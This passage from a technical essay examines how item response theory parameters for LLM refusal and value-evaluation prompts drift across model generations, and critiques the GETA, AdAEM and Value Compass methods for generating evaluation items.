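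| GPQA | 48.2% | 56.3% |
| GSM8K | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| MATH | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| PopQA | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| TriviaQA | 25.8% | 25.3% |

The rate of flagged questions roughly doubled on the two maths benchmarks and hardly changed on the two tests of factual recall. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the increase, since a model has to be good at maths before it consistently answers such questions correctly and is marked wrong. If so, the questions' curves stayed the same, and the newer models reached the ability range where those curves fall. But the rates would also rise if Qwen3's training had changed which questions are hard for its models, and they don't show whether the same questions were flagged in both generations. Distinguishing the two explanations would require calibrating the same questions separately on each generation and comparing the linked parameters, which none of these studies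 did.

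## Why value items chosen on one set of models stop separating the next

A prompt with an estimated discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0 is an obvious choice for the team's short test. If the estimates are right, it provides information of 1.00 about a model at θ = 0. On next year's models it may provide only 0.02, for three separate reasons:

| Stage | Discrimination | Trait level of the models | Information | Standard error with 20 such prompts |
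|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated at selection | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| True value for the same models | 1.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Stricter models, same curve | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Stricter models, flatter curve | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.53 |

The first loss comes from selection bias. The team chose the prompt partly because noise had raised its estimate, so its true information was never more than 0.36. The second loss occurs because next year's models are stricter, which halves the information even if the response curve doesn't move.

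The third comes from a different mix of traits. Suppose refusing this prompt also requires spotting a harmful request inside a story, and both traits have a discrimination of 1. With a noise variance of 0.5, the earlier formula for an omitted trait gives a slope of 1.2 if stricter models are slightly better at spotting such requests (γ = 0.3) and about 0.3 if they are much worse (γ = −0.7).

Recalibrating on a second group of this year's models would have exposed the inflated estimate before anyone reused the prompt. Harder prompts would offset the rise in strictness. Neither step would help with the flatter curve, which the team can discover only by calibrating on the new models.

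How much information each of the last two causes removes depends on which comes first. If the curve flattens while the models are still at θ = 0, information falls from 0.36 to 0.023, and the move to θ = 1.5 then removes only 5% of what remains. The move would remove a larger share if the curve were still steep.

The refusal rate is a poor guide to these losses. Models at θ = 1.5 refuse the prompt 86% of the time if its slope is 1.2, but only 61% if its slope is 0.3. At the lower slope, the prompt splits the new models more evenly but provides far less information about them. Keeping the prompts that split models most evenly worked well within one pool of models, but a team using that method here would keep this prompt despite the lost information.

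### Training towards shared norms

All three losses can also affect exam questions, but value items have a further problem because developers deliberately train away the differences these items measure. A small model usually can't match a large one at mathematics, but it can learn to refuse a request for a bomb recipe just as reliably. If most developers want that refusal, their models will converge on it.

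Convergence weakens a test even if the models stay where the prompts are most informative. With 20 prompts that each provide information of 0.36, the error variance of a trait estimate is 1/7.2, or 0.14. If the models' traits have a standard deviation of 1, real differences between the models account for 1/(1 + 0.14), or 88%, of the variance in the estimates. If the standard deviation falls to 0.3, they account for 0.09/(0.09 + 0.14), or 39%. Each prompt still provides the same information, but the team would need about 222 of them to get back to 88%.

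Scores on old benchmarks can make this convergence look more complete than it is. In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models produced less and less toxic text on an older benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts. But a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo produced much more harmful text on newer datasets, so the models had improved more on familiar prompts than in general.

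Recent models also react similarly when the form of a question changes. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and hedonism. Each model first answered a 40-item questionnaire about abstract values, then 1,440 questions that set two values against each other, such as security against personal freedom in a dispute over government surveillance.

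On average, a value's priority shifted in the same direction in 7.8 of the ten models between the questionnaire and the conflicts, compared with about 6.2 if each model had shifted at random. Tradition and benevolence rose in all ten. These shared shifts mean that rewriting an abstract item as a concrete dilemma changes what it measures, though they don't show that the models hold the same values. The old parameters therefore couldn't be carried over to the dilemmas.

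Instructions have an even stronger effect. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to argue as someone who favours or opposes a value, the scores fell in the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. If a developer changes a model's default instructions between two calibrations, the model could express different values without being retrained.

### The missing hard end

When models get nearly every exam question right, testers can write harder questions that still have right answers. Writing a prompt that only stricter models refuse is less straightforward. One way is to ask for something less harmful, but beyond some point refusing is a mistake. For example, a model that won't explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife is no safer than one that will. Another way is to disguise a harmful request. Refusing is then still the right response, but it also depends on seeing through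 the disguise, so the prompt measures a second trait.

Items about political leaning have no preferred direction. If developers train every model to stay neutral, more extreme statements won't separate the models, because every model will decline to agree with them. The remaining differences may show up only on particular disputes, and finding those disputes would require testing.

### When the scored response lies in the middle

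A value item can reverse direction between cohorts even though its response curve never changes. For example, a prompt might ask for the maximum dose of a common painkiller. Lax models give a number, strict ones refuse, and those in between give the number with a warning. An answer that gives the number with a warning scores 1, and any other response scores 0.

A hill-shaped curve like that of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suits this item:

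P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ + 1))) × 1 / (1 + exp(2(θ − 1)))

The probability of a warning peaks at 0.78 for a model at θ = 0 and is lower on both sides. Now fit an ordinary 2PL to three cohorts, each with half its models at one trait level and half at another:

| Cohort | Trait levels | Probability of a warning | Fitted discrimination | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | −1.5 and −0.5 | 0.27 and 0.70 | 1.84 | −0.95 |
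| Middle | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | undefined |
| Strict | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.70 and 0.27 | −1.84 | 0.95 |

A team that calibrated on the lax cohort would pick this prompt for its steep slope. The prompt would look useless in the middle cohort, and in the strict cohort it would seem to measure the opposite of strictness.

Keeping the old parameters here loses information and can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the test consists of many such prompts. A new model at θ = 0.5 gives a warning 70% of the time, so the parameters from the lax cohort place it at −0.5. A stricter model at θ = 1.5 gives a warning 27% of the time, so they place it at −1.5, below the less strict model.

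Recalibrating might not reveal the error. If all the prompts have this shape and the same peak, their slopes all turn negative together. The responses alone don't determine which end of the scale is which, so a program set to favor positive slopes will reverse the scale and again report a discrimination of 1.84 and a difficulty of −0.95. The parameters would look invariant even though high scores now mean laxness. Adding a few prompts scored for plain refusal, or including some old models in the new cohort, would expose the reversal.

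The team can also avoid the problem by scoring the three responses in order, with 0 for a bare number, 1 for a warning and 2 for a refusal. The version of the 2PL for ordered categories can then use all three. If the responses have no natural order, the team could use propensity intervals instead.

### GETA and items written to order

If fixed items stop separating models, a test could write new ones as it runs. Jiang and colleagues built such a system, GETA, and used it to measure value conformity, which is how reliably a model's responses comply with human values. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 2. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the results are now mainly of interest for the method.

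The eight models first answered 15,000 existing items, 5,000 each on social bias, ethics and toxicity. Jiang and colleagues used the answers to train three neural networks. The first estimates a model's trait from its responses. The second estimates an item's discrimination and difficulty from the eight models' responses to it. The third, based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, writes a new item for any requested discrimination and difficulty.

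The test then runs for ten rounds, each with these steps:

1. GETA estimates each model's trait, starting from a few seed items.
2. It sets a target for the next items, with a difficulty equal to the estimated trait and a high discrimination, because this maximises information.
3. The generator writes 100 new items near the target.
4. All eight models answer the new items, and GETA estimates the items' actual parameters from the responses.
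5. The ten items closest to the target go towards a new estimate of the model's trait.
6. Items that miss the target by more than 0.5 go into a training set. Once enough have accumulated, the generator trains on them and so learns to write items outside the original range.

In one run on recognising virtues, the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.51 after the first round, 1.41 after the second and 0.81 after the third, and the generator moved to easier items as the estimate fell. The published examples have estimated discriminations of 2.7 to 4.3. With only eight models, values this high are probably due largely to items that split the models almost perfectly.

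To check validity, Jiang and colleagues correlated GETA's scores with public safety leaderboards, with results on unseen items of the same kind and with results on items from other datasets. They then removed parts of the system. These are the averages over the three comparisons:

| Version | Average validity |
|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.875 |
| Generator not updated during the test | 0.868 |
| Fixed pool of items instead of the generator | 0.859 |
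| Fixed pool and maximum likelihood estimation | 0.759 |
| Generator and maximum likelihood estimation | 0.488 |

Most of GETA's advantage over older adaptive testing comes from its estimation method, variational inference. With that method already in use, writing new items raised validity by only 0.017. On items from other datasets, the fixed pool did better than full GETA (0.834 versus 0.793). These results are weak evidence that models from 2023 needed newly written items, although a fixed pool would presumably do worse as models improved.

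### Cohort size and cohort membership

Jiang and colleagues also repeated the social bias test with smaller cohorts, to show that GETA works with few models. This is how well four methods agreed with the safety leaderboards:

| Method | Eight models | Six models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scores on the fixed items | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive testing from a fixed pool | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
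| Adaptive testing with a learned selection rule | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| GETA | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

In the second row, adaptive testing's agreement with the leaderboards doubles when the cohort loses half its models. This makes no sense as an effect of cohort size, because fewer models should make the item parameters noisier.

The likely explanation is which models were removed. The cohort of six lacks Llama 2 70B and Orca 2 13B, and the cohort of four also lacks GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. On social bias, adaptive testing from the fixed pool had rated Llama 2 70B above Llama 2 7B, but the larger model gave biased responses 81% of the time, compared with 40% for the smaller one. The leaderboard from the company Enkrypt AI also ranked the larger model as more biased. Dropping Llama 2 70B therefore took a conspicuous error out of the comparison.

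The table covers one of the 28 ways to choose six of the eight models and one of the 70 ways to choose four. Averaging over many random choices would separate the effect of how many models are used from the effect of which ones are used. Correlations over so few models are also very unstable. With four models, two unrelated, normally distributed sets of scores are equally likely to have any correlation from −1 to 1.

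Jiang and colleagues rescaled correlations to run from 0 to 1 in their main validity results. If they did so here too, 0.41 corresponds to a slightly negative correlation. Comparisons within a column are fairer because all four methods evaluated the same models. GETA came first in every column.

### Whether GETA keeps its scale

Jiang and colleagues state that the generator can change while "preserving the scale invariance of IRT", citing the 1993 study by Reise and colleagues. That study treats invariance as something to test and found an item that failed. It doesn't establish that new items automatically fall on the old scale.

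Within a single run, GETA's scale stays fixed because the same eight models answer every new item, acting as shared respondents, and the network that converts their responses into item parameters doesn't change while the generator trains. The same pattern of responses therefore always leads to the same difficulty.

This works less well for items far outside the original range. If all eight models fail an item, its estimated difficulty depends mainly on the network's training and prior assumptions. The network also cannot distinguish items that measure different traits but have the same pattern of responses. The generator could drift towards items that test reading comprehension, and GETA would still assign them a difficulty on the value conformity scale.

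The claim is weakest when the cohort changes, which is the situation GETA is meant for. The network for item parameters takes the responses of those eight models, so new models would require a new network, and its scale would need to be linked to the old one through old models or old items. GETA's published scores are also scaled so that the lowest model in the cohort gets 0 and the highest gets 1. A new model that scored below the lowest or above the highest would change the other models' scores, even if their behaviour and the items stayed the same.

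### AdAEM and questions written to divide models

GETA aims for items at each model's own level, whereas *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looks directly for questions on which models differ. It argues that static value questions, often generic or already in the training data, capture only the values that models share. The ICLR 2026 version of *AdAEM* specifies that these are common safety values, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. For example, nearly every model will agree that fairness matters, but models may disagree about whether to allow overwork.

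AdAEM starts from 1,535 general questions on topics such as migration policy. In each of 1,500 rounds it picks a topic, favouring those that have produced divisive questions before but also trying neglected ones. Language models then write three narrower questions on the topic by adding a country, a law or a recent event. Four cheaper models answer each question with a stance and three reasons, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini labels which of Schwartz's ten values the reasons express. A language model rewrites the question as long as this clearly improves its score. A panel of the four cheaper models and five stronger ones then gives the question its final score.

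The main part of the score is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the models' distributions of values lie from the panel's average:

JSD = Σ αᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p_M)

Here pᵢ is the distribution of values that model i expresses in response to the question, p_M is the weighted average over the panel, αᵢ is the model's weight, and KL is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose two equally weighted models can either express security or not. The divergence is 0.53 bits if their probabilities of expressing it are 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.01 bits if they are 0.9 and 0.8. If both are 0.99, the divergence is zero, however important security may be. Duan and colleagues approximate this quantity by comparing the sets of values and the wording in the models' answers.

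A question with high divergence does not necessarily have high discrimination, because it may split the models in a way that is unrelated to their other answers. Duan and colleagues provide some evidence that models' answers are related across their questions. They divided the final set of 12,310 questions at random into five parts and report a reliability of 0.90 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the parts are. By the usual formula, two parts of about 2,460 questions each would correlate at about 0.64, which is modest for so many questions. A set of 20 questions would give a very noisy result.

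Instructions also change the measured values. When Duan and colleagues told OpenAI's o3-mini to reflect a particular value, its score for that value rose from 76 to 99 on average, and its scores for opposing values fell from 76 to 41. As with the propensity scales, this is a fairly easy test to pass.

### Whether the questions separate other models

Duan and colleagues used the questions to compare 16 models. Of the 19 models they list as used in the study, 13 helped produce the questions. Besides the nine models on the panel, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini helped enlarge the set, GPT-4o helped prepare the starting questions, and GPT-4o-Mini labelled the values in the answers. The ranking includes models from outside this group, but it doesn't compare how well the questions separate models in the two groups.

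AdAEM's most direct comparison with older tests doesn't settle this either. GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4 look much alike on static questionnaires and clearly different on AdAEM, but all four belonged to the panel that scored the questions. Questions chosen because they divided these models should divide them again, so some of the difference is probably selection bias.

The other six models are not very independent of the process, because four of them (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Max and Llama 3.1 405B) have relatives that wrote or scored questions. The other two, Google's Gemini models, had no relative among the 13. Duan and colleagues found that models from the same family tend towards similar values regardless of size. A better test would choose the questions without using any model from one developer, then check whether they separate that developer's models from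 the others better than the original 1,535 do.

Duan and colleagues show that newer models write questions about more recent events, such as GPT-4o's question about German protests against arms shipments to Ukraine. This keeps the topics current, but it doesn't show that last year's questions still separate this year's models. GETA offers a little more evidence of transfer to later models. Its toxicity items clearly separated several GPT versions that looked almost equally harmless on RealToxicityPrompts, but GETA's cohort had included two GPT models.

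Rerunning AdAEM for every generation would restore the differences but would also make generations hard to compare. A model's score for a value is its estimated chance of expressing that value more strongly than the other models in the comparison, so if every model expressed security more strongly by the same amount, no score would change.

### Static and evolving items on four models

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, built a public platform on the same principle, covering 33 models and 27 values. Its generator balances maximising the differences between the evaluated models against making sure that the answers express values, which excludes neutral questions about science, for example. When a new model appears, they add it to the set and generate new items.

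A static benchmark gave o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B nearly the same scores on Schwartz's values, while evolving items gave them clearly different ones. This is expected, because the generator of the evolving items maximises differences between the models under test. The result therefore confirms that the optimisation works, but not that the differences are large.

If developers in China and the United States train towards similar norms, the similar static scores of their models could be correct. Yao and colleagues instead treat these scores as a sign of a bad test, partly because DeepSeek-R1 comes from China and Gemini from the United States. Duan and colleagues likewise call it counterintuitive that GLM and GPT attach equal importance to hedonism. A test that rules out similar scores in advance can't be used to look for convergence between models.

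The static format causes part of the similarity. In a separate comparison by Yao and colleagues, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored implausibly high on moral judgments and questionnaires, but much lower on the text they wrote in response to realistic prompts. A questionnaire can measure whether a model knows the approved answer, so changing the format might reveal real differences without anyone selecting items to show them.

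### The case against selecting for difference

Selecting divisive items can make small differences look large. Suppose two models give the same answer to 950 of 1,000 questions. If a shortened test keeps the 100 most divisive questions, including all 50 on which these two models disagree, their agreement falls from 95% to 50%. The shortened test may still rank the models correctly, but anyone who takes its scores as a description of the models will overestimate how much they differ.

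Scoring by wins can further exaggerate the difference between models. Suppose one model expresses security in its answers to 950 of 1,000 questions and another in its answers to 910, with 900 questions in common. Their rates are 95% and 91%. If we count only the 60 questions on which they differ, the first model wins 50, or 83%.

The more serious problem is that the selection discards prompts that all 60 models refuse, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. These prompts have no measurable discrimination, so both the information formula and AdAEM's score would remove them. Yet if a future model complied with one, that would be the most important result the test could produce. The information formula assumes that a new model follows the same response curves as the old ones, so it can't account for a model that is strict in general but dangerously helpful on one subject.

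Duan and colleagues reply that existing benchmarks already measure shared values well enough, and that developers have instilled these values in most models through training. A user choosing between two models benefits from knowing how they differ, which high scores on shared values don't show. They also argue that static scores can hide conflicts between values, since a model can't give top priority to every value at once.

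This answer works well for comparing models but less well for safety, because it assumes that somebody keeps running the old benchmarks and that high scores on them show that models really share the value. The toxicity results of Jiang and colleagues are evidence against the second assumption, since a model that looked harmless on an old benchmark produced much more harmful text on newer ones.

Whether to keep a low-discrimination item depends on why its discrimination is low. If every model passes it and a failure would be serious, the team should keep it in a separate list of pass-or-fail checks. It would add almost nothing to the trait estimate, and averaging it with other items could hide a failure.

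An item with a modest slope can also be worth keeping if it covers a kind of request that the steeper items miss, or if it works as an anchor at a trait level where the team has few others. The team needs to rescore a warning prompt like the one about painkillers before deciding whether to keep it. The team can drop a prompt if the models split on it only because its wording is ambiguous and the split is unrelated to their other responses.
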